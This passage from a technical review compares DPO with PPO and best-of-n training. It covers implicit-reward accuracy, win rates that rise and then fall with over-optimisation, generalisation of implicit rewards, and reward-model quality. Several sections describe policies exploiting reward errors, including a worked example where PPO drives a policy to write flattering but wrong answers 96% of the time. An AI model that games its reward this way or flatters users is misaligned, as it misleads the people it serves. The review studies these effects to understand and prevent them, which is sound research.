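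To see how the ranking changes during training, they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. For Pythia, they tracked 1,000 training pairs over five passes through the data. When the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the margins had grown on pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly.

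The size of the reference policy's preference for the rejected response determines how hard a pair is to reverse. Write c for the log of the reference probability of the rejected response over that of the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the implicit margin reaches βc, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example of the rare good answer, c is ln 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the margin must reach 0.46 and the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.49. Longer responses can make the requirement much stricter. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and the reference policy assigns the rejected one's tokens 28% higher probability on average. Then c is about 50, the margin must reach 5, and the policy has to assign the recorded preference a probability of 99.3%, which noisy labels rarely justify.

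A low ranking accuracy is therefore not always a fault. Chen and colleagues derive the ranking that a perfectly trained policy would have. If a share α of labellers prefers the chosen response, the policy's ideal odds for it over the rejected one are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the reference model writes the rejected response 100 times as often as the chosen one and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours the chosen response only if more than about 61% of labellers prefer it. If only 52% prefer it, the policy in the example of the rare good answer is close to optimal, even though it writes the rejected response 40 times as often as the chosen one.

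Real policies fell far short of this ideal. For the four chat models on AlpacaFarm, the median ideal ranking accuracy over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as almost certain evidence that everyone shares the preference. This makes the ideal too high if only a few people rated each pair.

Ranking accuracy is also only loosely related to what users see. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability under any policy, so the policy will almost never write either response in a test pair word for word. Training on a pair helps only if it also changes the probability of similar text. A policy may have learned to write clearer answers in general while still giving a particular clear answer a lower probability than a particular muddled one.

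### Win rates rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues compared implicit-reward accuracy with the quality of a policy's responses in their 2024 study of over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. For each size, they tried seven values of β with each of three losses, 63 combinations in all. The losses were standard DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops widening a margin once it reaches a fixed size.

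Every run began with supervised fine-tuning on the summarisation data, followed by one pass through the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues measured each policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the reference policy at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training. To calculate win rates, they used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset.

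As the KL divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after the first quarter of the data and got worse as training continued, so the decline began before they had seen any pair twice. In Guo and colleagues' offline DPO run, the win rate also dropped late in training.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policies drifted much further from the reference policy than larger ones did, and they began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept policies closer to the reference than DPO or SLiC did, and the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogues, also improved and then deteriorated under DPO and SLiC.

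In conventional RLHF, over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps improving while true quality falls. These runs had no separate reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit, yet the same pattern appeared. Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from earlier research on RLHF fits it well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

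where R is the measure of quality, here the win rate, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Quality rises while d is small, peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support this particular formula.

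Implicit-reward accuracy did little or nothing to predict the decline. Under DPO and SLiC, it had almost no correlation with the win rate. Under IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship. Training loss was no better a predictor. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest implicit-reward accuracy could therefore keep a policy whose win rate has fallen well below its peak. Developers should instead judge fresh responses from each checkpoint.

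Chen and colleagues' results help explain how ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge. They tracked Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy through one pass of DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 training prompts. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the policy's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out data was still falling, so the usual test for overfitting would not have detected the problem.

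Chen and colleagues then varied the reference policy's influence on the loss and found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when that influence was stronger. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

If implicit-reward accuracy behaves in the same way, it rises with the win rate early in training and keeps rising as the win rate falls. A single correlation between the two could then be near zero, even though they are closely connected at each stage. Implicit-reward accuracy might still be informative for policies that have stayed close to the reference.

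Measurement error could also hide a modest relationship. With 256 prompts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for both a win rate near 50% and an accuracy near 70%, so differences of a few points between policies would be hard to detect. The comparison of accuracy with win rate also used only Pythia models from 2023 and one summarisation task, so newer and larger models could behave differently.

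A 2026 result from newer models suggests the same conclusion. The pairs that trained Melikidze and colleagues' best DPO policy were much less useful than random pairs for training a separate reward model.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses, as in the second example in the table. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected, even though the chosen responses are meant to show the policy what to write.

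Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO begins. If the reference policy reproduces the distribution of these responses, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y|x)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability can only fall as the policy changes. Suppose the chosen responses are split equally between two kinds of answer, and the reference policy writes each half the time. If DPO shifts the policy to 80% of one and 20% of the other, the log-probability of the first rises by ln 1.6, or 0.47, and that of the second falls by ln 2.5, or 0.92. The average falls by 0.22, although the policy still writes only the kinds of answer that labellers chose.

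The win rates fit this account. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted them against the fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability, the win rates again rose at first and then declined. The best policies had lowered that average somewhat, and policies that lowered it further wrote worse summaries.

The lost probability may go to bad responses that no training pair contains, and the preference data often can't rule this out. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities. The policy could give them 50% each, or give them 0.1% each and put the remaining 99.8% on C, which the data don't cover. Rafailov and colleagues prove that whenever labels conflict in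 this way and some response is missing from the data, infinitely many policies reach the same minimum while giving probability to unseen responses.

They also demonstrated the effect in a small artificial task, where they could calculate the probability of every sequence. A recurrent neural network chose one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. DPO's results varied noticeably between runs, and in some the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. One pair constrains a policy far less than a real dataset does, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

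Rafailov and colleagues offer a further explanation based on how language models write one token at a time. In their analysis, a DPO policy's score for each possible next token estimates the reward the finished response will earn. That estimate depends on the scores of every continuation, including those that never appeared in training. If an unseen continuation's score is too high, the scores of the tokens that lead to it will be too high as well. When β is small, the highest-scoring continuation dominates the estimate, so a continuation whose score is too high distorts it more. This would explain why the implicit reward can fit the preference pairs well while the policy deteriorates, but the experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

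### Implicit rewards and separate reward models

A DPO policy and a conventional reward model can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. In an early comparison, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the policy's implicit reward was less accurate than the conventional reward model. The comparison used Llama-7B models and three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains automatically generated dialogues. The table also shows the accuracy of always choosing the longer response, and the average length in tokens of the policy's responses before and after DPO.

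| Dataset | Longer response | Separate reward model | DPO implicit reward | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 78% | 59 | 68 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 62% | 203 | 248 |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 62% | 57% | 100 | 164 |

On WebGPT and Stack, the implicit reward was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than the length rule. The WebGPT policy lengthened its responses the most, by 64%. The policies may have learned little from the pairs except to write more, but these figures don't prove it, because an implicit reward could reach the same accuracy in other ways.

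Rafailov and colleagues later measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward was explained by response length. Length explained much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter policy than for the larger ones, and more for policies that had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies on simple features first. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the course of over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

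Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested how well the implicit reward and a separate reward model work on unfamiliar data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

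To find out what kind of change caused the difference, Lin and colleagues varied the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with new ones that Llama 3 models generated and GPT-4 labelled. The separate reward model did better in both tests.

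### Why wording affects the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues investigated the cause using newer models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A conventional reward model calculates its score from its internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training on one also affects the scores of the others. The implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each exact token, and DPO can raise the probability of one wording while lowering that of another with the same meaning.

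For example, suppose a policy answers a question with a single word, which is "yes" 40% of the time and "no", "sure" and "never" 20% of the time each. In the training data, "yes" is labelled as better than "no". If training changes only the model's output layer, a DPO step raises the raw score for "yes" and lowers the one for "no" without changing the other two. Since the probabilities must add up to one, a small step might change them to 43.2% for "yes", 17.7% for "no" and 19.5% for each of the others. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" have changed by exactly the same amount, so the implicit reward is the same for both, even though only "sure" means agreement.

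Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen one-word responses stays at 50% however long training lasts. A conventional reward model can do much better if its internal representations separate agreement from disagreement. For longer responses, their analysis suggests that the implicit reward can do worse than guessing, because when training raises the reward of a chosen word, it tends to lower the reward of words that could easily replace it.

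An experiment with four models confirmed this. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. The implicit rewards and the separate reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

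This failure doesn't necessarily make the policy's answers worse. A policy that has learned to say "yes" doesn't also need to give "sure" a high probability, because a user sees only one answer. Implicit-reward accuracy can therefore understate the quality of a policy's responses as well as overstate it. Razin and colleagues didn't measure response quality in this experiment.

They also tested six models on larger datasets, with three repeat runs each. The table shows average accuracy. For models trained on UltraFeedback, "reworded" means responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. For models trained on the maths dataset RewardMATH, it means RewardBench's maths pairs, which cover similar material in a different form.

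| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse in both tests with reworded responses. After training on RewardMATH, it was almost perfect on new pairs from that dataset but close to chance on RewardBench's maths pairs, where the separate reward model remained almost perfect. Accuracy on one dataset can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another, even within the same subject.

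When models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on maths and code, however, the implicit reward was almost 10 points more accurate. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to further research. The result conflicts with a simple rule that implicit rewards generalise worse. It doesn't directly contradict Lin and colleagues' main experiments, which tested generalisation between datasets of chat, summaries and general questions and didn't focus on maths or code.

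The studies disagree more clearly about familiar data. Lin and colleagues found implicit rewards and separate reward models about equally accurate there, while Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards more than 10 points less accurate on UltraFeedback. The studies used different models and possibly different training settings. Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes through the data and the separate reward models for one, after tuning the settings for each. The implicit reward's disadvantage on familiar data therefore probably depends on how developers train it.

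Razin and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. The implicit reward uses the representations of every partial response as well as the finished one, and it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. They tested these differences by giving a conventional reward model the partial representations and by removing the reference policy from the implicit reward, and neither explained the gap. The difficulty of writing a correct answer didn't explain it either, since the implicit reward in the Hamiltonian experiment was highly accurate although the policy couldn't write one.

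### When the implicit reward labels new pairs

The accuracy of the implicit reward matters more directly if developers use it to label new training pairs, because they then train the next policy on its mistakes. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy from Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts, labelling the pairs with either the separate reward model or the policy's implicit reward. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

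| Labeller | Before DPO | After first DPO | Iterative round 1 | Iterative round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Labels from the separate reward model raised the first DPO policy's win rate by 3.8 points, while labels from the implicit reward raised it by 1.0. Both labellers learned from the same preference data, so the comparison supports the view that the implicit reward is a worse labeller because it generalises less well. The evidence is limited to one small model, and the final difference of 2.7 points is only about twice the sampling error expected from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

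In Lee and colleagues' 2026 comparison, by contrast, the implicit reward produced higher win rates than an external reward model over three rounds. Their external reward model was trained on different data, so it may have suited the policy less well. An implicit reward can therefore be a better labeller than a reward model trained on other data, even if a reward model trained on the policy's own preference data would be better still.

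## Is DPO less sensitive to reward-model quality than PPO and best-of-n?

Offline DPO uses less of a reward model's output than PPO does, so some errors that would harm PPO can't affect DPO. Badly scaled scores do no harm as long as their order is right, and a fixed dataset limits how far the policy can exploit responses that the reward model overrates. There is no good evidence that DPO is less sensitive to wrong rankings. In the most direct comparison, a weaker reward model hurt PPO more than DPO, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

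### How each method uses the scores

In PPO, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the score with the average it expects for that prompt. A score above the average makes the response more likely, and a score below it makes the response less likely. Leaving aside the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of each step, the average update follows the gradient

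$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

where r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. A response 2 points above the average therefore has twice the influence of one that is 1 point above it. PPO repeats this with fresh responses throughout training, so the reward model also has to score kinds of text that the policy didn't write at the start.

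Best-of-n involves no training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Only the top of the ranking matters, and no response can become more than n times as likely as before. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) gives the KL divergence from the original policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 1.8 for n = 16.

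Offline DPO often starts with the same selection step as best-of-n. If developers sample 16 responses and train on the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring, the chosen response is the one that best-of-16 would return. The reward model also determines the rejected response.

### Which errors hurt which method

Suppose a reward model ranks every response correctly but compresses the gaps between its scores. Best-of-n returns the same answers and DPO trains on the same pairs, but PPO makes smaller updates and the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

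DPO is more sensitive than PPO and best-of-n to small reward-model errors that reverse the ranking of two nearly equal responses. DPO gives the reversed label full weight, whereas the error barely changes PPO's updates and makes best-of-n return only a slightly worse response.

The methods differ most when a reward model greatly overrates a rare kind of response. Suppose one response in 1,000 is flattering but wrong, and always gets the highest score. Best-of-16 returns a flattering response to 1.6% of prompts, and 1.6% of DPO's chosen responses are flattering when they are selected the same way. Under PPO, rewarding a flattering response makes the policy produce more like it, and those are rewarded too. If flattering responses score 1 point more than all others and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes PPO's objective writes them 96% of the time.

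DPO can exaggerate this pattern too, because flattering responses win every pair in which they appear. But the dataset doesn't gain more of them as the policy changes, and overrating them by 10 points does no more damage than overrating them by 1. The size of the overrating doesn't matter in online DPO either, but flattering responses can become more common in the training data as the policy changes.

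Random errors are easier to quantify. Wen and colleagues analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

and the true quality of a selected response rises by ρ times as much as its score suggests, when both are in standard deviations. The table applies this to 16 responses per prompt.

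| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | True gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations | Correct DPO labels, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 92% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | Nearly 100% |

Even a mediocre reward model labels almost all of DPO's preference pairs correctly, so a more accurate one can improve the labels only slightly. It still improves the chosen responses, by the same amount as it improves best-of-16. DPO is therefore less sensitive than best-of-n only to the extent that correct labels matter more than the quality of the chosen responses, which is disputed.

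### Two reward models under PPO and DPO

Khaki et al. (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared how a weaker reward model affects PPO and DPO. They started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on example conversations and used 12,193 questions from WebGPT. The two reward models had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters each, but one was trained on a broad mixture of preference datasets and the other on WebGPT alone. Khaki et al. consider the broadly trained model better because it learned from more data and left a wider gap between its scores for good and bad responses.

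Their method, RS-DPO, samples 16 responses per prompt and keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a threshold. They express the threshold as a Bradley-Terry probability, so 0.85 means a gap of about 1.7 points. The table also includes supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response, which trains the policy to imitate best-of-16. GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which reports win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

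| Method | MT-Bench, broad training | MT-Bench, WebGPT only | AlpacaEval, broad training | AlpacaEval, WebGPT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 4.95 | 69.8% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 5.23 | 5.15 | 71.0% | 68.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.90 | 5.35 | 5.13 | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.35 | 5.24 | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.80 | 5.20 | 5.31 | 67.6% | 72.9% |

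The starting model scored 5.12 on MT-Bench and 60.2% on AlpacaEval. With the weaker reward model, PPO's scores fell by 0.16 points on MT-Bench and 4.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval. RS-DPO's scores, at a threshold of 0.85, fell by 0.11 points and 2.6 percentage points. Khaki and colleagues conclude that RS-DPO is robust to reward-model quality and PPO is sensitive to it.

The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The AlpacaEval test used 300 questions, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the runs are treated as independent, PPO's drop is 4.7 points with a standard error of 3.8, and it differs from RS-DPO's drop by 2.1 points with a standard error of about 5. The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.90, RS-DPO's MT-Bench score dropped more than PPO's, and at 0.80, RS-DPO scored higher with the weaker reward model than with the stronger one on both tests.

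A fixed threshold also yields different amounts of training data from the two reward models. At a threshold of 0.85, 33,755 pairs passed with the stronger, broadly trained model and 11,458 with the weaker one, whose scores were closer together. It is fairer to compare policies trained on similar numbers of pairs. DPO scored 5.35 on MT-Bench and 74.9% on AlpacaEval with 33,755 pairs from the stronger model, and 5.31 and 72.9% with 29,698 pairs from the weaker one. With smaller sets, it scored 5.35 and 71.9% with 12,611 pairs from the stronger model, and 5.24 and 72.3% with 11,458 from the weaker one. These comparisons suggest that labelling with the weaker model hurt DPO little, though they are no more precise than the others.

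PPO may also have been at a disadvantage. Even with the better reward model, it didn't improve on the starting model's MT-Bench score. Khaki and colleagues ran it for only 150 to 200 steps and, to save memory, stored the policy and reward model at reduced numerical precision. With better tuning, PPO's score might have dropped less when the reward model got worse, or it might have dropped more because it started higher.

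The choice of pairs mattered about as much as the choice of reward model. With the WebGPT-only reward model and one pair per prompt, using a random response as the rejected one, instead of the worst, lowered DPO's MT-Bench score from 5.24 to 5.04 but barely changed its AlpacaEval win rate.

### The same preference data under PPO and DPO

Another way to compare DPO and PPO is to train both on the same preference data. Errors in the data then reach the PPO policy only through the reward model trained on that data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with five datasets and Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The table gives averages over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, grouped by category. The starting model averaged 56.8.

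| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. But the gap between the best and worst datasets was 6.3 points for both methods, so neither was more sensitive overall to the quality of the data. On safety, PPO was less sensitive. Training on the Arena votes, which often favoured toxic replies, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

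Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets they tried. On the same UltraFeedback responses, DPO averaged 61.0 when the preference labels came from the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, and 60.3 when they came from one overall rating. That 0.7-point difference equals PPO's average advantage over DPO.

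The experiments varied the reward model's size and training data while keeping PPO's prompts the same. The mixture in the table combines UltraFeedback with five other datasets. Best-of-16 was evaluated only on the tests that require a written answer, so its averages aren't directly comparable with PPO's.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
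| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

Replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B version improved best-of-16 by 4.2 points but PPO by only 0.6, mostly through better maths performance. Of the four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst PPO policy. Ivison and colleagues conclude that it is hard to turn a better reward model into a better policy.

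The larger reward models helped more when PPO's prompts matched the test. The best policy trained with prompts from the GSM8K training set solved 62% of GSM8K's school maths test problems, compared with 46% for the starting model. But the 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse maths results with prompts from outside UltraFeedback. A weak reward model may therefore seem adequate until developers use it on unfamiliar prompts.

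The ranking of factors is less general than it sounds, because the datasets ranged from harmful to very good, while all four reward models were trained on data that Ivison and colleagues had already selected for good results. Training a reward model on poor data has a much larger effect, as the PPO results for the Arena votes show. They also didn't use the four reward models to label pairs for DPO, so their experiment can't show whether DPO would have gained more or less than PPO from the larger reward models.

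### PPO can magnify differences that best-of-n shows

In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the choice of reward model affected best-of-16 more than PPO. In 2026, Ma and colleagues found that it affected PPO more than best-of-n with the reward models they tested on Personalized RewardBench. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and a larger Qwen model judged how well the policy's answers met each user's criteria. The table shows average scores across the three subject areas, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a reward model, the policy scored 0.136.

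| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Best-of-16 and PPO ranked the reward models almost identically, but the gap between the best and worst was more than five times as wide under PPO. Every reward model improved the answers when used for best-of-16, but two of them made the policy worse under PPO than it was before training. Benchmark accuracy explains little of these differences, since the least accurate reward model came second under both methods.

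The KL penalty probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ma and colleagues set it to zero, so the policy could move any distance from the reference model in pursuit of higher reward. With the InternLM2-20B reward model, for example, the policy scored 0.214 on lifestyle questions but less than 0.01 in the other two areas. Ivison and colleagues tuned the penalty, and report that PPO could use a weaker one with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model than with the 13B version. PPO's sensitivity to the reward model therefore doesn't depend on the algorithm alone. The policies also differed greatly in size, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

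### How well accuracy predicts PPO and best-of-n results

Wen and colleagues controlled the quality of their reward models more closely. They trained ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on the same preference data with a different share of labels flipped at random. Each model then served as the gold reward for judging the other nine, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved by dividing its gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

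The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt and 0.61 for PPO. These correlations are moderate to strong by ordinary standards, though Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. However, reward models with similar accuracy produced very different policies.

The difference between best-of-n and PPO is also uncertain. When Wen and colleagues later varied the KL penalty, they reported a correlation of only 0.48 for PPO with no penalty, although they supposedly used the same reward models and penalty as in the main experiment. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. They suggest that a moderate penalty keeps PPO closer to its starting point and makes its results more predictable.

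They also tested which part of the ranking matters most. The most informative test pairs for PPO compared a top response with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one. The best-of-n result is surprising because that method returns only the top response. Perhaps top responses are too similar for any of the reward models to rank reliably, so accuracy on them doesn't separate the good reward models from the bad.

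These results probably overstate how well accuracy predicts performance in practice, because random label flips made the reward models differ mainly in the amount of noise. In another best-of-n test, the correlation was clearly lower for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for ones of different sizes trained on the same data. The study didn't test DPO. The nearest equivalent for DPO is the human-vote experiment with nine labellers, in which accuracy also predicted the results only loosely.

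### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged over 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. PPO stopped if the policy moved too far from the reference policy. On all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

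This is hard to interpret because the judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test. The judges were three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. If a policy improved in a way that a judge couldn't detect, its score wouldn't rise.

Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues identified the best policy by taking the highest score across many reward models and stages of PPO training. If the scores are noisy and most of the reward models have intermediate accuracy, the highest score is likely to come from one of those models by chance. The experiment shows that the most accurate reward model needn't produce the policy with the highest measured score, but it doesn't establish that extra accuracy does harm.

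Chen and colleagues also found that the reward models used to train the best policies often gave more varied scores than the most accurate reward models. This was true for relevance and completeness, but not for factuality.

### Why reward variance matters less for DPO

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how varied scores could help PPO and similar methods. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. If all the responses get nearly the same score, the term r − r̄ in the gradient above is close to zero, and the policy hardly changes.

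They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{0}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. Making all the gaps between scores ten times smaller cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. The bound applies to gains in true reward as well as in the reward model's score. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps.

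Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, PPO can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair wrong. The second model's accuracy can be as low as 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses. A reward model has this accuracy if it correctly ranks one response above all the others but reverses every remaining pair. PPO can still learn quickly from such a model if it also scores that response much higher than the others.

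This doesn't carry over to DPO, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy produces responses A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which is the right order with small gaps. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which swaps B and C. If the policy has one parameter per response, the first policy-gradient update to A's parameter is 63 times as large with the inaccurate reward model.

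When DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, the accurate reward model produces the pair A over C, and the inaccurate one produces A over B. Both pairs have the same weight in the gradient at the start of training, but A over C is the better pair.

Variance can still affect DPO indirectly. If developers keep only pairs with a large enough score gap, as in RS-DPO, a reward model with compressed scores yields fewer pairs. Rounding scores can turn small gaps into ties. Methods that train on score differences, such as reward-model distillation, depend on the gaps directly. Low variance can also mean that the responses really are almost equally good, so DPO has little to learn from them either.

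Khaki and colleagues say that better reward models usually give scores with higher variance, because they can tell good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues show that accuracy and variance don't always go together, and that the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. In their experiments, which rescaled the rewards to make them comparable, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, provided the imperfect one separated the policy's responses more. A reward model used for PPO therefore has to suit the policy as well as rank responses accurately, while only the accuracy requirement applies directly to DPO.

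### When DPO and two-stage training lead to different policies

In theory, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as DPO if the data are unlimited and both networks can represent the ideal solution. The two methods can produce different policies when one of the networks is too simple.

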